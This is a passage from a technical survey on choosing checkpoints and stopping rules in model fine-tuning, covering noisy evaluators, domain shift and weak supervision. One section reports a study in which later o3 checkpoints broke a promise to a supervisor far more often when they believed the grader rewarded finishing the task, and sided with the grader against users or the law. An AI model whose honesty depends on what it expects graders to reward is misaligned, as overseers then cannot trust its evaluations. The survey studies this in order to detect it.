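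Zhang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.5% for their rule of stopping after two consecutive falls, but this seems to make the rule look slightly better than it is. The rule that stops every reinforcement learning job at 65% should have a false-alarm rate of 100% on healthy ones, yet its reported rate is 64.5%. The denominator evidently includes other kinds of fine-tuning job, which that rule never stops. Among healthy reinforcement learning jobs alone, the false-alarm rate for two consecutive falls would be about 2.3%.

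Noise in the evaluations makes the rule less reliable. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 89% of the overoptimised jobs, and 91% of its stops were correct. At 0.12, it caught 70% of them, and 81% of its stops were correct. With the same correction as before, the estimated share of healthy reinforcement learning jobs it stopped at this higher noise level was about 22%.

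Evaluating more often allows training to stop earlier. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval and under 1% when evaluating after every 30%. But with more frequent evaluation, the true change between two evaluations gets smaller while the noise does not, so false alarms should become more common.

The number of falls $k$ also has to suit the interval between evaluations. With evaluations every 15%, the rule stopped 93 jobs at $k = 2$, 57 at $k = 3$ and 2 at $k = 4$, because few evaluations remain after a late peak.

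In the simulation, the evaluator shares no errors with the reward, because its score is the true quality plus independent noise. The results therefore show how well the stopping rule can work once a developer has found such an evaluator, which is the harder problem. Real declines can also be much smaller than the simulated ones, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. In the medical run with the weak verifier described earlier, the HealthBench score fell by only 0.015 after its peak. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a trial on logs from real training runs.

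### When the policy responds to being graded

Even an evaluator with entirely different errors can mislead if the policy behaves well because it expects to be graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

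They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

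| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the model assumes that honesty earns reward, its results on an honesty test resemble the right-hand column, and a developer would keep the late checkpoint. But the late checkpoint is much worse than the earlier one when the model assumes the opposite. A second honesty grader would not correct the mistake, because the late checkpoint's honesty depends on what it believes graders reward.

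Before the extra fine-tuning, this checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the left-hand column, so the test would not have misled anyone about it. The test could mislead people about a later model that has learned to expect honesty tests.

The early and late checkpoints differed in the same way on a second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also measured four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. This evidence comes from one training run, but it suggests that good evaluation scores can become less informative as reinforcement learning continues, even when the scores are accurate.

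A developer could reject checkpoints where the difference between the two columns is large. The difference was 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one. Measuring it requires fine-tuning two copies of every candidate, which takes a lot of compute. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take less, but capable models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

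### Whether the second evaluator can reject

A second evaluator protects a developer only if its verdict can change the decision. Before the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, the expert testers were the evaluators least connected to the training reward. Some of them raised doubts, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Their objection was vague, and OpenAI explains that it concerned tone and style more than flattery itself. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in its deployment process measured it. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial alone, so testing them one at a time had not revealed their combined effect.

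The company has since added sycophancy evaluations to the process and committed to blocking a launch because of qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. Testers will sometimes object to a harmless change of tone, so this rule will delay some good models.

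## Validation data that are scarce, come from elsewhere or measure something else

Checking answers against known correct ones avoids the mistakes that model judges share. A developer can hold back some labelled examples from training and keep the checkpoint that does best on them. But even if every label is right, the examples may be too few to tell a good checkpoint from a lucky one or may come from the wrong population, or the score may not measure what the developer wants.

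### Why the best-looking checkpoint is partly lucky

Suppose the true accuracies of a run's ten checkpoints are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The developer tests each checkpoint on a separate sample of 400 questions. At an accuracy of about 80%, this adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

The highest of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so oracle selection would gain 1.54 points over picking at random. The measured scores vary more than the true ones. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} = 2.24$ points, and the highest is on average 3.44 points above the mean. True differences account for a fifth of the variance in the measured scores, so on average only a fifth of that lead, 0.69 points, is real. The expected selection gap is therefore $1.54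 - 0.69 = 0.85$ points, and the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by an average of $3.44 - 0.69 = 2.75$ points.

In general, let $X$ be the true score, $Z$ an independent error and $\hat{X} = X + Z$ the measured score. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

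In the example, the fraction at the end is $1/(1+4)$. The fraction is always positive, so a higher measured score predicts a higher true score, however large the noise. The researchers who fitted the gold-reward curves described earlier used this formula to show that such noise can't explain why the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. A decline requires either noise that breaks the formula's assumptions or errors of another kind, such as a reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

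If all the scores are equally noisy, the checkpoint with the highest score is still the best choice, but it is a mistake to take its score at face value. If some scores are noisier than others, the highest-scoring checkpoint may not be the best choice. For example, a checkpoint that scores 3 points above the mean with an error of 2 points has an expected true lead of 0.6 points, while one that scores 2 points above the mean with an error of 1 point has an expected true lead of 1.0 points.

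More questions reduce the luck, though slowly:

| Questions per checkpoint | Apparent lead of the pick | True lead of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 1,600 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 6,400 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| No limit | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Checkpoints usually all answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Only the questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If two equally accurate checkpoints differ in this way on 8% of 400 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 if each answered a separate set of 400. Separate sets would need four times as many questions to reach the same standard error.

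The true accuracies of real checkpoints are also correlated. This has the opposite effect, because ten checkpoints are then equivalent to fewer than ten independent candidates, and there is less to gain from choosing among them.

### Sixty mathematical runs

Chang and colleagues measured how much validation data help in practice. They used 60 finished runs of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems, from 19 combinations of model and training settings. The models had 1.7B to 14B parameters, and each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. The runs came from a collection of 75, in which the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points in test accuracy, so there seemed to be plenty to gain from choosing the checkpoint well.

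They compared three signals. The first, generated accuracy, is the share of validation questions that a checkpoint answers correctly. Likelihood is the usual validation loss, meaning the average negative log-probability per token that the checkpoint assigns to the reference solution. Checkpoint agreement needs the questions but not the answers. Every checkpoint $c_t$ gives an answer $a_t(x)$ to each question $x$ in a set $\mathcal{J}$, the most common answer is $a^*(x)$, and the score is

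$$s(c_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{J}} \mathbf{1}\big[a_t(x) = a^*(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule keeps the checkpoint that most often gives the majority answer. This works if correct answers coincide while mistakes scatter. If six of ten checkpoints make the same mistake, the four that are right each lose a point, so agreement would be a poor guide in a run where most checkpoints had learned the same exploit.

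Each rule chose a checkpoint using 32, 64, 128 or 256 validation examples, or all of them (305 to 313, depending on the dataset). Chang and colleagues averaged over 200 random orderings of the examples and measured the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions. They then made three comparisons, here in percentage points of test accuracy with 95% intervals:

| Rule | All examples against 32 | Against choosing by likelihood | Against keeping the last |
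| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Likelihood | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More data improved the first two rules, and both beat choosing by likelihood. But neither was shown to beat keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data. Choosing by likelihood did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, so the middle column compares the other rules with a weak baseline.

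The last column doesn't show that the rules are equal to keeping the last checkpoint, either. For generated accuracy, the interval runs from an average loss of about a third of a point to an average gain of about the same size. Results also varied a lot across the 19 combinations, which the averages don't show. Generated accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 combinations and lost to it in 10, while agreement won in 12 and lost in 7.

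With only 32 examples, choosing by generated accuracy scored 0.31 points lower than using the last checkpoint (−0.71 to 0.06), and it matched the last checkpoint only with the full set. A developer with a few dozen examples may therefore do better to use the last checkpoint, although this difference is also unresolved because the interval includes zero.

These comparisons reanalysed runs that already existed. To test the pattern on new ones, Chang and colleagues fixed their procedure in advance and trained 12 models on commonsense questions, in four combinations of model and settings. They used up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions:

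| Rule | 1,024 questions against 32 | Against choosing by likelihood | Against keeping the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Likelihood | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

A third analysis repeated the comparison on 12 of the mathematical runs with a larger pool of 1,024 distinct validation questions. Checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy scored 0.35 points above the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34, which includes zero but does not rule out a useful gain. Across 48 runs on GSM8K, checkpoints chosen by agreement beat the last checkpoint by 0.25 points (0.03 to 0.47). This is weak evidence for choosing a checkpoint, because it is one of nine subgroup intervals and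 only just excludes zero.

The last checkpoint probably did well partly because the learning rate in these runs fell steadily towards zero, which made the late updates small. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports tests of an 8B model with a constant learning rate instead. At the highest rate tested, the validation loss ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above its lowest point in the run, so the last checkpoint would have been a very poor choice. Chang and colleagues also trained their models to imitate reference solutions, with no reward model to exploit. Their result is a reason to include the last checkpoint in any comparison, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning against a faulty reward.

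### Reporting the peak of a run

Chang and colleagues also measured how much luck inflates a result when researchers report the same test score they used to choose the checkpoint. They split each test set in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Choosing by agreement never used the labels, but it showed the same effect on a smaller scale, with a gain of 0.28 points on the half used for choosing and a loss of 0.03 on the other.

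This also affects oracle selection as a yardstick. The best checkpoint was 0.97 points more accurate than the last on the full test sets, but some of that lead would disappear on new questions. A selection gap measured on a finite test set is therefore partly due to the best checkpoint's luck on that set, and no selection rule could close that part of the gap.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports how its reinforcement learning results change with the rule for selecting a checkpoint. It compares four ways of deciding where to branch a partly written solution into alternative continuations. Each is tested with three models in two domains (mathematics and programming), which gives 24 training runs. The main results use the checkpoint with the best average over three tests. An appendix recomputes all of them using each test's own best checkpoint, and again using the checkpoint at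 a fixed step.

Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each test raised the average score by 0.52 points over the main rule, but the three scores in a table row then come from three different models. Compared with the fixed step, this choice added 1.98 points for the two older branching methods and 1.71 for the two new ones, so the main rule must have added about 1.3 points over the fixed step. Some of that gain may be real, since a run can get worse after its peak.

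After the change of rule, a new method still had the highest average in mathematics for all three models, which was the paper's main claim, but smaller differences did not hold. In mathematics with the OLMo model, one new method led the other by 23.3 to 22.2 under the main rule, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step. In programming with the Qwen model, where the four methods were within 0.8 points of each other, a different method came first after the change.

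Peak selection also favours runs that are tested more times. In the OLMo mathematics group, the run with the simplest method lasted 460 steps and the one with the leading method lasted 340. Both were tested every 20 steps, so they had about 23 and 17 chances to peak, respectively. The imbalance helped the older method here, but it could just as easily have helped the new one. Several of the winning checkpoints also can't be retested on fresh questions, because the OLMo and Nemotron mathematics runs saved no weights. Their best scores come from the validation log.

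### Validation data from another population

A large validation set gives a precise estimate of performance on the population it came from, which may not be the one that matters. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a suite of image-classification tests in which a model trains on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and is then tested on a new one. DomainBed standardised three ways of selecting a model.

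In training-domain validation, the developer holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This needs no extra training runs, but it assumes that whatever works best on the known domains also works best on the new one. Leave-one-domain-out validation tests that assumption by treating each known domain in turn as the new one. With three domains, the developer trains three models with the same settings, each without one of the domains, and scores each model on its left-out domain. The developer then uses the settings with the best average score for a final run on all three. This method needs extra runs and selects only settings, which can include a number of steps, so it can't show which checkpoint of the final run is best.

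The remaining method uses labelled examples from the new domain, which makes it a form of oracle selection. DomainBed limits the benefit by evaluating each training configuration on the test domain only once, at its last checkpoint, so early stopping on test data is impossible.

Low-light photography provides a recent example of a shift that held-out training data can't reveal. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) examines two benchmarks for brightening dark photographs, LOL-v1 and LOLv2-Real, which score a model by how closely its output matches a normally lit reference image. The paper tested a model on validation and test images every 1,000 training iterations. On LOL-v1, the validation and test scores moved together, and choosing the checkpoint by test score gained only 0.08 to 0.16 decibels over choosing it by validation score.

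In LOLv2-Real, the test set's reference images are darker than the training set's. An early checkpoint that still left its pictures too dark therefore scored well on the test set, and choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflated the result more than it did on LOL-v1. Chance can't easily explain the difference, because it should matter less with LOLv2-Real's 100 test images than with LOL-v1's 15. A developer could not have identified the early checkpoint using a validation set taken from the training images. It is unclear whether a developer should want that checkpoint, since its advantage comes from darker reference images that users may not prefer.

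Often a developer does have examples from the new population but no labels for them, such as scans from the hospital that will use the model. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) proposes a version of checkpoint agreement for this case. A reference labelling, which stands in for the missing labels, assigns each scan to a class. The score of a checkpoint $\theta$ is

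$$s(\theta) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\text{scans that both } \theta \text{ and the reference put in class } c}{\text{scans that the reference puts in class } c},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Averaging over classes matters when one class is rare. If the reference labels 90% of scans healthy, a checkpoint that calls every scan healthy agrees with it on 90% of scans but gets a score of only 50%. The method can still fail if the reference is wrong about the new population, because it then favours checkpoints with the same errors.

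A checkpoint's own predictions can also serve as the signal. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects checkpoints by the nuclear norm of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which tends to be high when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, its method had an average accuracy 12.4% above the best competitor. For another benchmark, the paper notes that the competing methods report their best target accuracy, which requires the labels, while its own method selects a checkpoint without them. However, a better final result doesn't show that the nuclear norm picked the right checkpoint, and a model would also score well if its predictions were confident and spread over many classes but wrong.

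*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) selects checkpoints by the geometry of a model's internal representations, that is, by how it arranges examples relative to one another. For one run on small images, it compares three such scores with oracle selection:

| Selection by | Epoch chosen | Accuracy on shifted data | Selection gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
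| Oracle | 199 | 89.75% | 0 |
| Torsion | 199 | 89.75% | 0 |
| Torsion and curvature combined | 160 | 86.25% | 3.5 |
| Curvature | 60 | 71.25% | 18.5 |

The paper concludes that torsion and the combined score come close to the oracle and do much better than random or early-epoch selection. But epoch 199 looks like the end of a 200-epoch run. If so, simply keeping the last checkpoint would also have had a gap of zero, and the combined score would have done worse than that. Showing that a score is useful requires runs in which the last checkpoint is not the best.

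*TopoGeoScore* (2026) develops a related score that uses only the original data and no examples from the new population. Developers can therefore use it before they know where the model will be deployed, but it picks the same checkpoint for every deployment. If two deployments have different best checkpoints, the score must pick the wrong one for at least one of them.

Most tests of label-free scores compare checkpoints produced by a single training method. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) argues that a hospital also has to choose the method, so it tests 13 scores across ten methods. This is harder because a score can rank the checkpoints of one run correctly and still misrank checkpoints from different runs. O'Neill and colleagues found this with ordinary validation loss. Among models with the same base model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss went with higher judged quality,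 but the relationship did not hold across model families.

### When the score measures something else

Validation loss is convenient because training already computes the same quantity, but developers usually care about something else, such as the number of correct answers. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.1, and 9.2 if that probability was 0.0001, but it counts as one error either way. A model that becomes more confident during training can therefore get more answers right while a few confident mistakes raise its average loss.

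Apicella and colleagues tested how much this matters on 26 tabular and two image datasets. They trained small networks on the tables for up to 20,000 epochs and ResNet-50, a larger network, on the images. For each run they chose a checkpoint either by validation loss or by the test metric computed on the validation data, first with all checkpoints available and then with early stopping at a patience of 20 epochs. The next table shows the 95th percentile of the gap, as a share of the best test score, for tabular models trained with cross-entropy. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, and the Matthews coefficient is a correlation between predicted and true classes.

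| Test metric | Loss, full run | Same metric, full run | Loss, early stopping | Same metric, early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Matthews coefficient | 16.5% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 32.4% |

The metric one cares about was a better signal than the loss when the full run was available, but a worse one in every row when early stopping was used. A likely reason is that accuracy can change only in coarse steps. The smallest datasets have 1,000 rows, which leaves about 135 for validation, so each step is 0.7 points. Accuracy may easily stay flat for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, and the early-stopping rule then ends training. The loss registers much smaller improvements, so training continues. A developer could use the loss to decide when to stop and the metric to choose among the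 saved checkpoints, a combination that Apicella and colleagues suggest for future work.

The choice of signal mattered even more on images. For models trained with cross-entropy, choosing by cross-entropy after a full run gave a 95th-percentile accuracy gap of 18.3%, compared with 1.8% when choosing by accuracy. C-Loss, which caps the penalty for any single example, did about as well as accuracy, with a gap of 1.6%. These results fit the explanation that a few extreme examples distort the average loss.

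All these percentages probably overstate what a better rule could recover, because they are measured against the highest test score in the run. For a small dataset, that can be the highest of 20,000 scores on 100 test rows, and luck can inflate it. The percentages may also not carry over to language models, which Apicella and colleagues did not test.

For language models, the evidence on validation loss is mixed. Chang and colleagues found that selecting by validation loss gave worse checkpoints than keeping the last one. O'Neill and colleagues found that it ranked models from the same recipe in the right order more often than not, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (negative because a lower loss goes with higher quality). The data used by O'Neill and colleagues may explain some of the difference. A model had revised every training output until the output passed the same evaluation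 that later judged quality, so imitating those outputs closely was a good way to score well. A mathematics problem, by contrast, has many correct solutions, and a model can solve it while assigning a low probability to the reference solution.

A task score can also be too narrow. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two epochs, the judged quality of their models stopped improving while the models' general ability to follow instructions declined. Someone who looked only at judged quality would have had no reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint.

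Developers can also select a checkpoint by its reward model score instead of its loss. Chang and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, as an early case of choosing a fine-tuned model this way. During supervised fine-tuning, the reward model is still a separate evaluator because the policy is not trained against it.

### Choosing a start for further training

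A fine-tuned checkpoint is often only the starting point for reinforcement learning. The test signal is then the quality of the model after reinforcement learning, and the checkpoint that scores best beforehand may not lead to the best final model.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Eight epochs on the same data produced a better model than two after fine-tuning, but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly but limited later gains.

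They looked for better predictors and found one in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, an unbiased estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, suppose model A always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves each problem 30% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A scores 50% and B 30%. With 64 attempts, where one success is enough, A still scores 50% but B scores almost 100%. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem. A's attempts at any given problem all succeed or all fail, so they provide no training signal, while B's can provide one on every problem.

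Kang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each signal and the accuracy of fine-tuned models after reinforcement learning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the signal ranked the models perfectly.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
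| Choice of training examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of training examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Validation loss does well here, although it was the worst signal in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. The results are compatible because the targets differ. A rising loss can indicate that a model fits its training solutions too closely, which may not reduce its accuracy now but limits the solutions it can find later. The lower rows have no entries for the loss because models trained on different data have no common validation set for a fair comparison.

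These correlations come from two models and one subject. A third model, Qwen3-4B, reached about the same accuracy after reinforcement learning regardless of how many examples it was fine-tuned on, so there was little variation to predict. Kang and colleagues also report the best performance over several reinforcement learning runs and checkpoints, which introduces some peak-selection bias, though they average each score over 64 repetitions to limit the noise. Pass@64 takes a lot of compute because every candidate must attempt each problem at least 64 times.

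The wrong starting checkpoint can even make the next training stage fail. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30B model to run Python code while it reasons, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Only the run from epoch 8 was stable, and the other two eventually collapsed, although epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8.

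At epoch 1 the model called the tool often but had not learned to use it well, and reinforcement learning amplified this poor tool use. The software that generates outputs and the software that computes updates should assign the same probabilities to the same text. At epoch 16 the mismatch between them was about five times as large as at epoch 8, a problem that was harder to see than the one at epoch 1. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the quirks of the teacher model that wrote the training solutions. They recommend choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and by the length of the model's answers, but three starting points are too few to show how well that rule works in general.

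The starting checkpoint for training on preference pairs usually also serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss, so it has to suit both roles. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often made a poor reference model. They argue that fine-tuning rewards imitation, whereas preference training needs a model that can tell better responses from worse ones. Their alternative, RewardRank, estimates how well a candidate checkpoint already fits the preference objective, without further training. In the best case, it raised the final length-corrected win rate by 67.6% relative to the baselines.

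So a low validation loss was a good sign before reinforcement learning on mathematics but an unreliable one before preference training. A developer can find out which signal works for a given pipeline by running the second stage from a few checkpoints and comparing the outcomes with each candidate signal. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting a straight line to the results of such trials to predict the final accuracy of the remaining checkpoints. Each of their reinforcement learning runs took up to five days, so even a few trials require considerable compute.

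## Labels from a weaker or unreliable supervisor

Validation labels can also be wrong, because annotators misread questions and a small model that labels data for a larger one makes many mistakes. A developer can still hold back some of these labels and keep the checkpoint that agrees with them most often. Whether this works depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether a model can learn to predict the mistakes.

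### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and each label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the question. A checkpoint with true accuracy $a$ agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = (1-2e)\,a + e.$$

If the label error rate $e$ is below one half, measured accuracy $m$ rises with true accuracy $a$, so the ranking of checkpoints doesn't change. With $e = 0.2$, checkpoints with true accuracies of 80% and 85% score 68% and 71%, which are far too low but in the right order.

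Label errors weaken the signal by shrinking the lead from 5 points to 3. When two checkpoints give different answers, exactly one matches the label, whether or not the label is right. The random variation in the difference between their scores therefore stays about the same, while the difference itself shrinks to 60%. Telling them apart takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many examples as with correct labels. At $e = 0.4$ it takes 25 times as many.

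*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) supports validating on noisy labels by showing theoretically that a classifier with nearly the highest possible accuracy on them is also close to the best classifier for the true labels. This doesn't guarantee that noisy labels will rank two mediocre checkpoints correctly. Suppose half of all items are positive, 40% of the positives are mislabelled, and every negative is labelled correctly. A checkpoint that is right on 95% of positives and 80% of negatives has a true accuracy of 87.5%, but its accuracy on the noisy labels is 69.5%. A checkpoint that is right on 80% of positives and 90% of negatives has a lower true accuracy, 85%, but a higher noisy accuracy, 73%. The ranking is reversed because the label errors, although random within each class, affect only the positives.

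*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) turns the idea into a stopping rule. It holds back part of the noisy data for validation and applies the usual patience rule to accuracy on that part. The validation data has to be separate because a network can memorise random errors in its training labels but can't predict them in labels it has never seen.

### Errors that a model can learn

A supervisor that always misjudges the same kind of question makes the same mistakes on held-out data. Let $a_c$ be a checkpoint's accuracy on correctly labelled items and $a_w$ its accuracy on mislabelled ones. Then

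$$\text{true accuracy} = (1-e)\,a_c + e\,a_w, \qquad \text{agreement} = (1-e)\,a_c + e\,(1-a_w).$$

With random errors the two accuracies are equal, which gives the earlier formula. With learnable errors they can move apart. In this invented example, 20% of the labels are wrong:

| Checkpoint | Right on correctly labelled items | Right on mislabelled items | True accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
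| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 80% | 92% |

The rule picks B, which gives a selection gap of 4 points. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor only makes the rule more likely to pick the wrong checkpoint. A faulty reward model causes the same problem because it overrates the same kinds of answers on fresh prompts.

B scores 5 points higher than A on the correctly labelled items, so it did learn something useful. But it scores 40 points lower on the mislabelled ones. The correctly labelled items are four times as common, so the 5-point gain makes up for only 20 points of that loss.

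*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared classifiers on small photographs with 40% label noise, where the chance of a wrong label depended on the image. One classifier had a true accuracy of 69.9% but scored only 45.9% on the noisy validation labels. Another had a lower true accuracy but scored higher on those labels, so a developer choosing by validation score would have deployed the worse model. These were differently trained models rather than checkpoints of one run, but choosing a checkpoint by its score on noisy labels can fail in the same way.

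Researchers who have true labels for a test set can check how often this happens. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the test accuracy at the epoch that noisy validation selects, the best test accuracy in the run, and the average over the last few epochs, so readers can calculate the selection gap.

A perfect checkpoint would agree with the labels exactly as often as the labels are right, which is 80% of the time in the example, so a checkpoint with a higher agreement score must have copied some of the errors. A developer who knows the supervisor's accuracy, perhaps from a small set of true labels, could therefore tell that B's 92% is too high. This check misses milder cases such as A, which agrees with exactly 80% of the labels but still copies 40% of the mistakes.

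### A weak model teaching a strong one

The best-known experiments on learning from a weaker supervisor are in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to provide a ceiling for comparison. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The tasks were chess puzzles, the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, and 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions.

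They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a later experiment in which GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter model on science questions. The supervisor answered 64.7% correctly, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.46.

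The student beat its supervisor in nearly all the settings that Burns and colleagues tried. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks, but students trained on reward modelling usually recovered only about 10%.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes. It had seen each example at most once, so memorising individual examples can't explain the fall. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, the student would become a copy of its supervisor and its PGR would fall to zero. When the two models were closer in strength, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

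### What perfect stopping would have gained

To measure how much this overfitting reduced performance, Burns and colleagues identified the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the true test labels. On language tasks, its PGR was about 15 percentage points higher than the final checkpoint's, and 10 points higher than that of the checkpoint chosen with held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, it was about 5 points higher than the final checkpoint's.

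These figures are selection gaps, divided by the distance between supervisor and ceiling:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{best}} - \text{PGR}_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{chosen}}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A gap of 10 PGR points would be 2.9 points of accuracy in the science example, but only half a point where the supervisor and ceiling are 5 points apart. On language tasks, stopping on weak labels closed about a third of the gap left by keeping the last checkpoint, so weak labels were a useful but not a good signal for when to stop.

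Stopping training based on accuracy on true labels is oracle selection. It requires the missing labels that the weak supervisor is meant to replace, and Burns and colleagues say it isn't a valid method. They also note that noise slightly inflates the best accuracy in a run.

They did better by changing the training loss. Their confidence loss trains the student partly on its own answers:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}(x)\big).$$

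CE is the cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to between 0.5 and 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student learns first from the supervisor's predictions and then increasingly from its own rounded ones. It can then keep an answer that differs from the supervisor's.

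When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the loss cut the gap between stopping on true labels and stopping on weak labels from 15 PGR points to roughly 5. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it also raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, far more than perfect stopping would have added. However, smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training. The loss is also practical only for classification with few classes, because its rounding threshold relies on knowing how common each class is.

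### The same error rate with different errors

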